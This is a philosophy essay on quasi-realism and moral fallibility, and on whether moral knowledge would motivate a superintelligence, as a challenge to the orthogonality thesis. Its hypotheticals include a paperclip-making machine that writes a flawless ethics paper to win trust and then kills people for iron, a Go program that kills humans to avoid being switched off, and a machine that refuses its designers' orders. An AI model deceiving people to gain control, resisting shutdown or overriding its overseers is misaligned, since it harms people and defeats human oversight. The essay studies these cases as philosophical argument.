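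An anthropologist who has no attitude to eating pork herself may know that the people of some village think it wrong. They might even rely on her to predict what their elders will condemn, but she would still only know about the villagers' views, not that eating pork is wrong. Crediting someone with moral knowledge therefore takes more than planning to rely on her. She must also make the moral judgment herself, which for an expressivist means having the relevant attitude. She cannot first acquire the knowledge while remaining indifferent and then acquire the attitude because of it.

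Valencia Pacheco thinks that Gibbard and Blackburn explain what state of mind a person is in when she credits someone with moral knowledge, but leave out how the attitude she is assessing could be knowledge. A belief that Leon Trotsky died in Coyoacán can be well supported by evidence, but it seems confused to say this of a desire to learn German, even if the desire is sensible. He suggests that beliefs can count as knowledge because they aim at truth, and that people judge them by how well they serve that aim. Desires do not seem to aim at truth, so it is unclear why anyone should assess moral judgments this way if they resemble desires.

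He proposes that moral judgments aim at something similar to truth. A correct moral judgment would remain stable as the person who made it became more coherent, imaginative, mature and sensitive to detail. Evidence and careful thought are then good ways to reach stable judgments. This answers the question only if we can say what counts as an improvement.

### Who decides what is an improvement?

Blackburn's account of moral error also depends on improvement. In *Ruling Passions* he says he admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. Other people form bad opinions when they lack these, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he is any different. So if I worry that I am mistaken about eating meat, I am worrying that I would change my mind if I were, say, better informed or more imaginative. When I say that someone else is mistaken, or that I used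 to be, I am simply disagreeing.

Not every change of mind is an improvement. A blow to the head might change my views about meat without giving me any reason to think they had been wrong. For Blackburn, to call a change an improvement is to express admiration for it, so each person uses her current values to judge which changes are improvements. Even if she asked a wiser friend, she would have to use her own values to decide who is wise. Blackburn borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing their boat at sea. They can inspect any part of the boat while standing on another, just as we can question any of our values while relying on others.

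People may therefore disagree about what improves a person's moral judgment. Lenman imagines someone who respects only moral opinions that would survive great suffering. Even the traits on Blackburn's list can conflict. A nurse who became more sensitive to her patients' pain might become less coherent, since she would want to give each of them more time than she had. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge 2015) therefore suggests considering a person's standards for judgment, including her priorities among them, instead of a list of traits.

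Those standards might themselves change as she improved. Bex-Priestley imagines a great hall of possible people, arranged by traits such as how well informed and how sensitive they are. Suppose I admire Irene most. If Irene thinks she would judge better if she were more like Jon, I should believe her, and Jon may admire someone else in turn. The series may end with Edna, who would not change anything about herself. It may also go on forever, or lead back to Irene. Bex-Priestley suggests that in these cases the truth is whatever everyone from some point in the series onwards agrees on. If there is no such point, I could never settle on the truth.

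Nothing guarantees that everyone's series leads to the same place. Irene might admire both Jon and Jerry, who admire very different people, and your series and mine might never converge. Caligula's series might end with Caligula himself. He is already coherent, and he would welcome information about how to hurt people, but he would see greater sensitivity to their pain as a handicap. An agent could become far more intelligent in Bostrom's sense without improving in all the ways that Blackburn admires.

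### Egan's objection

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan argues that Blackburn has not avoided smugness. He calls a moral belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead her to give it up. Ridge notes that improvement could be judged by her present standards, by those she would have after all the changes, or by those she would have at the time of each change. He prefers the last reading, because the holder of a belief that is stable in this sense has no rational way of abandoning it.

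Egan thinks that quasi-realists are committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

- There is no kind of moral error that other people are open to but against which I have a guarantee in advance.
- Other people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
- My own stable moral beliefs cannot be mistaken.

The first claim is that I have no special protection against moral error, since Blackburn rejects such smugness. The second is that other people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken. Caligula's belief that torture is right may be stable, but we disapprove of torture and so call his belief false. The third, that my own stable moral beliefs cannot be mistaken, seems to follow from Blackburn's account of error. If my belief is mistaken, some improvement in my outlook would lead me to give it up, and if it is stable, no improvement would. I can therefore know, without examining any of my moral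 beliefs, that none of them is both stable and mistaken, though I cannot say this of Caligula's. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, both prominent realists, have endorsed versions of the objection.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. Blackburn accepts that a view is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but not that it is true if it would survive every change its holder would regard as an improvement. A man who grew up in a cult might think that people improve only by becoming more obedient. His faith in the leader would be stable in Egan's sense. If he became more curious, he would lose that faith, and this would be an improvement, though he would never see it as one. Blackburn can say that he himself might be in a similar position.

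Ridge thinks this exposes a flaw in Egan's argument as stated but does not remove the difficulty. Sebastian Köhler had already complained that Blackburn does not say what state of mind someone is in when she thinks "I might be stably mistaken". It is easy to explain what I think about the man in the cult, since I admire curiosity and he does not. To think the same about myself, I would have to suppose that some change would be an improvement even though I would never admire it, and it is unclear what attitude that would be. Ridge allows that it would beg the question to assume that, in my own case, there is no difference between an improvement and what I regard as one. But quasi-realists have promised to explain such thoughts, so they need to say what the difference is.

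Ridge's own answer depends on the difference between "would" and "could". I believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, but I admit a tiny chance that it won't. In the same way, I can believe that my view of torture would survive every improvement while admitting that it might not. These beliefs conflict only if I am certain that my view is stable, and anyone certain of that is smug, whether or not she is an expressivist.

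Ridge supports this with an account of "might". To say that a moral view might be false is, roughly, to say that some acceptable standard for weighing the evidence would not require much more confidence in the view than in its denial. But expressivists must then explain what it is to be more or less confident of a moral judgment, which is different from caring more or less strongly. I may be quite sure that it is slightly wrong to break a promise to water a neighbour's plants, but very unsure whether it is seriously wrong to eat meat. Ridge assumes that they can explain this, and admits that this is a large assumption.

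Later writers have explained moral fallibility in different ways. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* argues that "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty, and then asks how an expressivist should understand that uncertainty. Gamester's *Fallibility without Facts* stays closer to Blackburn. It defends a theory of correct moral judgment inspired by the idea of stability through improvement, which does not require moral judgments to represent facts.

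Bex-Priestley thinks Ridge has not escaped Egan's conclusion. Even if I am not certain that any of my moral judgments is stable, I can ask what would follow if one of them were. A realist can answer that it might still be false, but Bex-Priestley argues that an expressivist has to answer that it would be true, since the changes expressivists approve of are the ones they consider improvements. If so, quasi-realism fails in its attempt to recover all the moral claims that realists can make.

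Bex-Priestley does not think this asymmetry matters much. An expressivist could avoid it by hoping that even Caligula would eventually be willing to change, or by saying that Caligula's judgments are true for Caligula. Bex-Priestley finds neither option plausible, and accepts that he has a guarantee he cannot extend to everyone. He can still doubt any of his moral judgments, including the most basic, but he can't consistently think that some of them are false and beyond any correction he would accept.

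Lenman responds that smugness is a vice in the way people argue with each other, and that the opposite vice is a craven lack of confidence. He admits to being rather smug about the wrongness of torture and doubts that readers will blame him, but he also remembers that history is full of people who were equally sure of views he rejects. A quasi-realist can be as humble in moral disagreements as she expects others to be. This is a good answer to the charge that she will behave arrogantly, but Egan's objection is about what she can consistently think.

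Bex-Priestley seems to be right that quasi-realists lose something, but not much. A woman who grew up among slave owners may wonder whether anything could have persuaded her that slavery was wrong if she had never left. Quasi-realists can make sense of this, because she is using her present values to judge a person she might have become. They can also make sense of her fear that she is still overlooking some cruelty that would horrify her if she noticed it. But they cannot easily make sense of the thought that her present values are wrong in a way that no improvement she would accept could reveal.

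## Would a superintelligence that knows the moral truth be moved by it?

If quasi-realists may say that killing is wrong, that this is true and that people know it, critics of the orthogonality thesis can try to turn the same words against the thesis. Their argument concerns a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every area of interest:

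1. There are moral truths, for example that it is wrong to kill people to make paperclips.
2. It is possible to know these truths.
3. A superintelligence would know them.
4. Anyone who judges an act wrong is moved, at least to some degree, not to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would be moved to act well.

Premise 4 is motivational internalism. Nobody can know that an act is wrong without judging that it is, so premises 3 and 4 imply that a superintelligence would have some aversion to killing. The aversion might be weak, and a strong desire for paperclips might outweigh it. But even a weak aversion would matter, because the machine would take its iron from a mine instead of from people whenever the mine was just as convenient.

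Some people may expect, without any argument, that a superintelligence that knows the moral truth would be moved by it. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes an "unspoken assumption" that better-performing AI systems will also be safer and more moral.

### The Moral Realism Tall Order

The mathematician Olle Häggström examined moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in Bostrom's account of machine goals in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he gives the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to the combination of views that would make a superintelligence good:

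- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

The last of these is stronger than premise 4 because it requires the agent to act well, not just to feel some pull in that direction. The argument therefore no longer has to show that a weak motive would lead to good conduct, but it becomes harder to believe. Plenty of intelligent people do things they think are wrong, so anyone who accepts the Tall Order has to hold that a sufficiently intelligent agent wouldn't.

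Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but admits that it would undermine one of his arguments. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a better goal. He now concedes that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, and the Tall Order implies that it can't.

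He concludes that people should give the Tall Order some probability and lower their estimate of the danger from AI accordingly. Suppose someone would otherwise put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10%, and thinks the Tall Order has a 25% chance of being true. She should lower her estimate to 7.5%, assuming that the true morality favours keeping humanity alive.

A more hopeful realist might compare moral truths to mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will share moral values. It does not claim certainty, because it would still be unclear what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them. The comparison supports premises 1 to 3 much better than premise 4. A very intelligent machine would probably be very good at mathematics, but learning that 97 is prime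 does not give anyone a new desire. This realist therefore needs a separate explanation of why moral truths would motivate a machine that knew them.

### Can a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what "intelligence" means. The usual argument that AI threatens humanity's existence combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like a human being's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the kind in Bostrom's definition. People can reflect on their goals and revise them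 for ethical reasons, so a machine with more general intelligence than people should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to take over the world, and they see no reason why a machine with that intelligence would not question its final goal. The example doesn't quite support this, because a general who gives up a battle to win the war has changed her means and kept her final goal.

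Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that such a program might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they do not expect it to realise that killing all humans is bad, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

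Häggström replies that being able to think something can mean being able to consider whether it is true, or being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligent Go program could consider any thought that a human can. But intelligence helps an agent avoid false conclusions, so no superintelligence would conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "likely to reduce the number of games I win", the claim may be false. If it means "contrary to the Ten Commandments" or "likely to reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program can see that the claim is true without being moved by it, because it cares only about Go. Müller and Cannon need a meaning of "bad" on which the claim is true whatever the program wants and recognising its truth would change what the program wants, which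 amounts to the Tall Order.

Müller and Cannon have a reasonable complaint about decision theory, the mathematical theory behind much of this discussion. Decision theory describes an agent by its probabilities, which represent what it expects, and its utilities, which represent what it wants. The standard theory explains how the agent should revise its probabilities when it gets new evidence, but treats its utilities as fixed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* likewise objects that this theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are independent. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher Olav Vassend, who points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities instead. He is right, but the theory does not specify which new utilities would be an improvement, so it gives a paperclip maker no reason to prefer human welfare.

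Dung accepts that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, but thinks it would usually keep them because, as Bostrom argues, an agent that changes its final goal is less likely to achieve the original one.

### Arguing about ethics without realism

Müller and Cannon consider whether relativism could rescue the argument that AI threatens humanity. If any goal is as good as any other, reflection cannot improve a machine's goals, however intelligent the machine is. But they think relativists could call human extinction bad only according to their own ethics, and would have to admit that there is no way even to discuss whether they are right.

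Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that moral realism is true, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He cites a 2018 podcast interview in which Blackburn said that when philosophers like Parfit and Scanlon call themselves moral realists, it often seems to amount to thumping the table and saying it is true that you mustn't stomp babies. Blackburn added that he was just as certain of this as they were.

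An expressivist can say that human extinction would be terrible, give reasons, and tell anyone who disagrees that they are mistaken. She does not have to say that all goals are equally good, which would express an indifference between goals that hardly anyone feels. The orthogonality thesis does not imply that claim either, since a goal can be appalling even if an intelligent agent could have it.

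People who reject realism can still argue about ethics, but that does not show they could persuade a paperclip-making superintelligence. Moral arguments between people usually rely on shared attitudes. Someone who objects to a factory because its smoke makes children ill is counting on her listeners to care whether children are ill. The superintelligence could agree with everything she said about the smoke and not care.

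Müller and Cannon also suggest that a machine might see that its goals are wrong but lack the motivation to change them. They doubt that this helps, partly because they wonder whether a superintelligence without any motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But a paperclip maker has plenty of motivation and lacks only the moral kind. Their other question, whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, is much better, and the answer depends on what moral insight is.

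### What quasi-realists seem to grant

Quasi-realists seem to accept every premise of the critics' argument. They say that there are moral truths and that people know some of them. *Higher Order Expressivism*, a doctoral thesis by an expressivist, even defends "moral facts that we can discover through non-scientific means". If such facts can be discovered, a superintelligence seems likely to discover them. Expressivists also tend to be internalists, because their theory easily explains why moral judgments motivate.

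But we learn less about machines from the premises when a quasi-realist asserts them. When she grants premise 1, she expresses her disapproval of killing people for paperclips, and nothing follows about what a machine would think. A realist might expect moral truths to bring different minds into agreement, much as astronomers in different countries agree about where Jupiter is because it is there for all of them to observe. A quasi-realist cannot explain such agreement merely by calling her moral judgments true.

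Premise 2 is that it is possible to know moral truths. A quasi-realist will agree, and will point out that people have often improved their moral views by learning more and by listening to those they had ignored. But people start with many of the attitudes that make this improvement possible, so she need not accept that an agent could reach the same views from any starting point. Gibbard's coherent Caligula could learn a great deal about his victims without coming any closer to moral knowledge.

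### Two ways of knowing that killing is wrong

Premises 3 and 4 are harder to assess, because "knowing that killing is wrong" could mean two things.

Knowing the moral truth could mean having moral knowledge in the full sense that a quasi-realist attributes to people. To know in this sense that killing is wrong, a person must judge that it is wrong, and so must disapprove of it. Premise 4 is then secure, since anyone with this knowledge already has an attitude that tends to stop them from killing. But this reading leaves little reason to believe premise 3. A machine skilled at prediction and planning might learn every fact about killing, including how much the victims suffer and how their families grieve, without coming to disapprove of it.

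Knowing the moral truth could instead mean being able to predict which acts people will call wrong. A superintelligence would almost certainly have this ability, if only because it would be useful for dealing with people. But on this reading there is no reason to believe premise 4. Someone planning a burglary knows that the householder would call it wrong, and may use this knowledge to choose a night when she is away.

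| | If knowledge includes disapproval | If knowledge is only prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would know that killing is wrong | Its intelligence does not guarantee this | Almost certainly true |
| Whoever knows that killing is wrong is averse to killing | True, because the aversion is part of the knowledge | False, because the knowledge is about what people think |

The argument looks sound only if we use one meaning in premise 3 and the other in premise 4. It then fails in the same way as concluding that Carla must be somewhere that lends money because she is at the bank of a river.

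A critic might look for a kind of knowledge between these two. People's actual verdicts are often confused, so perhaps a superintelligence would work out what they would think if they were better informed, more imaginative and more sensitive. Such a machine might make an excellent adviser, but its knowledge would still be about people. The burglar may be sure that the householder would object to his plan however carefully she thought about it, and still not be troubled.

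A critic might also argue that a machine could not predict human disapproval without feeling some. People often predict how others will react by imagining themselves in the same situation, and perhaps a machine would have to do something similar. But a novelist can imagine in detail what a murderer would want to do next without wanting to do it herself. If a machine could keep its model of human feelings separate from its own goals in the same way, it could predict disapproval without sharing it.

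### A perfect ethics paper

We can apply both readings to a version of Dung's example, a machine that writes excellent papers on ethics. Suppose a paperclip-making machine writes a paper arguing that killing people for raw materials is wrong. The paper answers every known objection and several new ones, and philosophers can find nothing to improve. The machine wrote it to win people's trust so that they would let it run a steelworks.

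If moral knowledge is only prediction, the paper is good evidence that the machine has it, because the machine predicted which arguments philosophers would find convincing and which examples would move them. But this knowledge gives it no motive to spare anyone, so it could submit the paper and still plan to extract the iron from its readers' bodies.

If moral knowledge includes disapproval, the paper does not show that the machine has moral knowledge. When the machine writes "so killing people for raw materials is wrong", it produces a sentence that people use to express disapproval, but it does not itself disapprove. Similarly, an atheist could write the best available guide to what the Catholic Church requires of its bishops without thinking that anyone has to obey those requirements.

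Critics may object that the atheist only reports other people's rules, whereas a perfect ethics paper would contain new moral insights. It might, for example, persuade its readers that some common practice is cruel, though none of them had thought so before. A quasi-realist can say that these readers have learned a moral truth, because the paper drew their attention to things they care about, such as suffering they had overlooked, and she shares the attitude they formed as a result. It doesn't follow that the machine cares about these things. People can learn from a machine that lacks the knowledge they gain, just as a doctor can learn from a thermometer that a patient has a fever.

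Writing the paper might change the machine, since thinking so hard about suffering could give it some concern for those who suffer. Expressivists have no reason to rule this out. But the critics claimed that a superintelligence must care about what it knows to be wrong, and the example shows how it might not.

### Amoralists

Dung also replies directly to the argument from internalism. He deliberately makes his task harder by assuming a strong version of internalism that allows no exceptions.

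The standard objection to this view is that amoralists seem possible. An amoralist understands morality very well in theory but is completely unmoved by it. We can imagine a professor who gives hospitals sound advice about medical ethics but embezzles from a children's charity and feels no guilt. When asked, she agrees that embezzling is wrong, and she seems to understand what she is saying. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists.

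Strong internalists usually allow that there could be people like the professor, but they deny that she sincerely judges embezzling to be wrong. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When the professor calls an act wrong, she means something like "what people call wrong". Another proposal, which Dung attributes to Bromwich, is that amoralists lack real competence with moral terms.

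Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral judgments will cause. Volunteers serve willingly by definition, but this only means that unwilling conscripts are not volunteers. Similarly, strong internalism is compatible with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung remarks is "not comforting".

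His reply works very well against a critic who takes her premises from quasi-realism. According to expressivism, a machine that lacks the motivating attitudes has not made moral judgments, and expressivism does not imply that intelligence would supply those attitudes.

The reply is less decisive against some other internalists. Lu notes that the necessary link between judgment and motivation may be conceptual or metaphysical, so internalism need not be just a claim about how we use the words "moral judgment". An anti-Humean like McDowell thinks that anyone who saw a situation fully would be moved by it, so an amoralist has missed something about the situation. Bromwich's proposal might also help the critics, since a lack of competence with a concept sounds like something greater intelligence could fix.

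Dung holds that, on all these accounts, the amoralist's defect has nothing to do with her intelligence, because she lacks only the right motivation. Anti-Humeans will reject this, since they think understanding and motivation are inseparable in such cases. But to refute the orthogonality thesis, they would have to show that an agent without this understanding must be worse at prediction or planning. The professor can predict exactly how the children will suffer when the charity runs out of money and how long the auditors will take to notice. If she has missed something about the situation, it does not seem to be anything that would help her get what she wants.

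Many internalists accept only a weaker view, which Dung calls conditional internalism. Like Smith's version, it says that moral judgments motivate only people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This weakens the critics' argument, because a superintelligence might sincerely judge that killing is wrong but fail to meet the condition. It could easily fail if the condition is being psychologically normal by human standards.

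Practical rationality looks more promising for the critics, since a superintelligence would surely be rational in some sense. But if rationality is skill at choosing means to ends, the paperclip maker already has it, and it is not clear why that skill should make it care about its moral judgments. If rationality also requires being moved by one's moral judgments, rational agents will by definition be moved by theirs, but then skill at planning is not enough to make a machine rational.

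### How many philosophers accept the premises?

Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards the views most relevant here.

| View | Share of those who answered |
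|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% |
| Cognitivism | 69.3% |
| Non-cognitivism | 20.7% |
| Internalism about moral motivation | 41.0% |
| Externalism about moral motivation | 39.3% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% |

The figure for expressivism comes from a separate question, which fewer people answered and offered four other theories of morality. The figure includes some people who also chose another theory, and 8.2% chose expressivism alone. Quasi-realists may have found the question about cognitivism awkward to answer, since they say moral judgments can be true but explain them as attitudes.

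In a survey cited by Dung, about 65% of metaethicists favoured moral realism, 41% internalism and 45% externalism. He notes that the survey did not ask about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, though he thinks this view plays only a minor role in current debates.

The critics' realist argument needs both moral realism, which is popular, and internalism, which is about as popular as its rival. If philosophers' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 25% of them would accept both views. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true share lower. Some of the philosophers who accept both views will also hold only conditional internalism, which is too weak for the argument. One contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, is inclined to accept a version of the argument but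 grants that there are good objections to both internalism and moral realism. Given how dangerous a superintelligence could be, that attitude seems sensible even for someone who finds the argument persuasive.

### The critics' best replies

Critics can insist that intelligence should include ethical competence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually every area of interest, and ethics is surely one of them. Passing a written test on the rules of the road doesn't make someone a competent driver, so perhaps writing good ethics papers doesn't make a machine ethically competent. If ethical competence includes acting well, a machine that kills people to make paperclips is not a superintelligence by that definition.

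This way of using the word is legitimate, but it makes the critics' conclusion that any superintelligence would be moral true by definition. A paperclip maker might be better than any human at engineering, persuasion and war, and it would be just as dangerous if people didn't call it a superintelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage. They doubt that it could escape human control as a superintelligence might, but that depends on whether it must question its final goal to outwit people, and their examples do not show that it must.

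Some historical evidence also suggests that intelligent people are better at ethics. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines. Some of those scientists, including Einstein, were Jewish and did not need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with Nazism. All of them had also grown up among people and had ordinary human sympathies that their intelligence could draw on.

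A different reply is that self-motivating moral truths would rule out far more goals than Bostrom suggests. He argues that an intelligent agent might lack the faculty for fully understanding them, but critics can fairly answer that the agent might need that faculty. If nobody could predict human behaviour well without understanding the moral truths, and anyone who understood them would be moved by them, then no agent could both outwit people and be indifferent to harming them. The orthogonality thesis might still be true of machines that count grains of sand, but it would be false of most of the machines people worry about. The main exceptions would be machines so powerful that they did not need to predict how people would react.

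This is probably the critics' strongest reply, because it connects moral knowledge to an ability that a dangerous machine would need. Its weak point is the claim that predicting people requires knowing the moral truth. A machine would have to know that an eighteenth-century slave trader thought slavery was acceptable to predict what he would do, but knowing that he was mistaken would not improve the prediction.

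### What a machine moved by moral truth might do

Even if the critics are right, a superintelligence moved by the moral truth might still be dangerous, because that truth might not favour human beings. Häggström discusses a possibility that Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires agents to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence moved by this truth would try to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by this standard, so the machine would replace them.

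If people could choose the machine's values, they might avoid this outcome. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills almost all of the accessible universe but people keep the Milky Way. But if the Tall Order were true, people could not impose this compromise, because the machine would do whatever morality required.

Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them. They do not advocate this view themselves, and they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. A machine with good values could also be hard to control because, according to *Against Coercion*, a moral agent has a duty to pursue the good whatever anyone commands. Such a machine would refuse to help a tyrant, but it would also refuse any order from its designers that it thought was wrong.

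Danaher raises the possibility that greater intelligence would lead to nihilism instead, by showing that no goal is worth more than any other. A realist has to consider whether this might be true. For a quasi-realist, saying that nothing is wrong is itself taking a moral position, perhaps by expressing tolerance of everything. The facts do not commit a machine to that tolerance, just as they do not commit it to disapproving of murder.

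Quasi-realists can respond similarly to the hedonium machine. A realist who is confident that a superintelligence would find the moral truth has some reason to defer to it, even when it says that humanity should be replaced with hedonium. A quasi-realist horrified by this plan can say that the machine is mistaken, and that its knowledge of physics and psychology doesn't guarantee that its values are better than hers. She still has a reason to read its arguments, because she may find something in them that she has overlooked and would care about.

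## Does the answer change if expressivism and realism become hard to tell apart?

Quasi-realists can answer the critics because they think moral judgments are attitudes, which a machine may lack however much it knows. But they also call moral judgments beliefs, and as they adopt more of the realists' language, it becomes harder to say which realist claims they still reject. If they don't reject any, they may no longer be able to answer the critics this way.

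### How minimalism creeps

Jamie Dreier named this difficulty the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. It begins with minimalism about truth and spreads to belief, fact and property. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, gives a minimalist rule for representation, on which a sentence represents lying as wrong if and only if it is true on the condition that lying is wrong. An expressivist who accepts minimalism about all of these can say that "lying is wrong" describes lying, states a fact about it and expresses a true belief, all of which Ayer would have denied.

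*Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* (Simpson 2017) gives an example of how similar expressivism and realism can look. Richard Boyd, a prominent moral realist, defined his realism by three theses: roughly, that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of our opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is often a reliable way to discover it. In a 2015 paper, Blackburn wrote that he agreed with all three.

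Quasi-realists generally reject the obvious way to tell expressivism from realism, which is to distinguish a robust kind of truth from a minimal kind. On that proposal, realists claim that moral judgments are robustly true, for example by corresponding to reality, while expressivists claim only that they are minimally true. Quasi-realists tend to think that minimal truth is the only kind, and many of them find the idea of a more robust kind unintelligible. Some realists, however, regard robust truth as part of what makes them realists. Akhlaghi concludes that the two sides cannot agree even on what divides them.

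### Are moral judgments beliefs after all?

Minimalism seems to give critics of the orthogonality thesis a new argument. Intelligent agents are good at forming true beliefs. Moral judgments are beliefs, and quasi-realists agree that some of them are true. So more intelligent agents should form more true moral beliefs, such as the belief that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Expressivists think that this belief consists in disapproving of such killings, so they cannot reply that a superintelligence might hold the belief without disapproving.

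The argument needs "belief" to mean more than a minimalist means by it. Intelligence leads to true beliefs about steel because false ones lead to failed predictions. If a machine thinks that steel melts at 500°C, its furnace will contain solid steel when it expected liquid, and a good learner will notice and correct the mistake. But if it thinks that killing people for paperclips is permissible, none of its predictions need fail. A minimalist counts both states as beliefs because people can express both in sentences that can be true, but that does not show that whatever corrects one will correct the other.

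Critics may point out that intelligence also improves mathematical beliefs, which nobody tests by experiment. But someone who denies a theorem usually contradicts axioms she accepts, and a proof can show her this. A machine that accepts norms requiring it to kill people to make paperclips need not contradict anything else it accepts.

Defining intelligence to include true moral beliefs would not help the critics, and neither would defining it as full rationality, because people who agreed about what every machine would do could still disagree about which machines were intelligent.

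### What explains a moral judgment?

Expressivists still need a way to distinguish moral judgments from other beliefs. Dreier suggests looking at what explains a person's having a moral judgment. Suppose Judith believes that knowledge is good in itself. According to Dreier, realists will explain what this belief consists in by relating Judith to the property of goodness. Expressivists will say that it consists in something like favouring knowledge for its own sake. They can then add that Judith's belief is true and that knowledge has the property of being good, but neither claim helps explain what it is for her to have the belief.

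Matthew Chrisman objected that realists cannot always give the explanation Dreier expects. Suppose Suzy falsely believes that a certain act of torture is permissible. Her belief cannot consist in a relation to the fact that the torture is permissible, because there is no such fact. Simpson thinks realists can answer that Suzy has a concept of permissibility because of some relation to the property of permissibility.

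However, he points out that some opponents of expressivism, such as error theorists, do not believe in such properties but still regard moral judgments as attempts to describe the world. Similarly, the nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed in a planet called Vulcan. No such planet existed for his belief to be related to, but he was still trying to describe the solar system.

Simpson therefore contrasts expressivists with representationalists, who think that we have to treat moral judgments as representations in order to explain them. The two groups may accept the same statements about the word "good" but put them in a different order:

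- A representationalist might say that people's use of "good" tracks goodness, that the word therefore represents things as good, and that this is why it means what it does.
- An expressivist says that people use "good" to express attitudes, that this is why it means what it does, and that it therefore represents things as good.

Dreier's test also has trouble classifying Ralph Wedgwood, a realist who explains moral thoughts by their role in thinking. On his account, anyone who thinks that cats are better than dogs is committed to preferring cats. This explanation does not mention the property of being better, so Wedgwood looks like a quasi-realist by Dreier's test.

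Alternatively, we can ask what a moral judgment is about, rather than what makes it a moral judgment. Quasi-realists can hold that someone who thinks murder is wrong is thinking about murder with disapproval, and that this fully describes what she thinks. Wedgwood would consider this description incomplete, because he believes that people who reason about what is better are trying to get something right, not just to make their preferences consistent.

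All these proposals suggest that a machine's design and training would explain what it disapproves of, if anything, just as a person's upbringing, the evolution of her species and her own reflection explain what she disapproves of. Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan, but he had earlier predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune's gravity caused those irregularities, so any good enough astronomer could have used them to find the planet, whatever she cared about. If attitudes and their causes explain moral judgments, wrongness does not lead minds to discover it in this way.

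### Golub's objection

Golub argues in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism* that if minimalism is true, no test of this kind separates expressivists from realists. Suppose a moral realist is someone who thinks representation explains what moral words mean. A thorough minimalist denies that representation, understood as a general relation between words and the world, explains what any word means, even "table", so by the same test she could not be a realist about tables either. But Blackburn and Gibbard want to be realists about tables and quasi-realists only about morality.

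Another test counts people as realists if they think moral words get their meaning by causally tracking moral facts. A similar test works for tables, since minimalists can accept that tables cause people to say "table" and that this helps explain what the word means. But David Enoch, a firm moral realist, thinks moral facts have no effects, so he would fail the test. Golub also considers a test that counts people as realists for either reason, but rejects it because it still relies on a kind of explanation that minimalists reject. He concludes that expressivists who accept minimalism can be genuine realists, not just quasi-realists.

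If Golub is right, expressivists may be entitled to call themselves realists, but it does not follow that moral facts will lead a machine to adopt good goals. Golub says that an expressivist realist still denies that moral words get their meaning by tracking moral facts. Enoch's view strengthens the point about machines, because if moral facts have no effects, they will not cause a machine to approve of anything. Enoch can hope that intelligent machines would find the moral truth by reasoning, but he needs to explain why they would start from the right assumptions.

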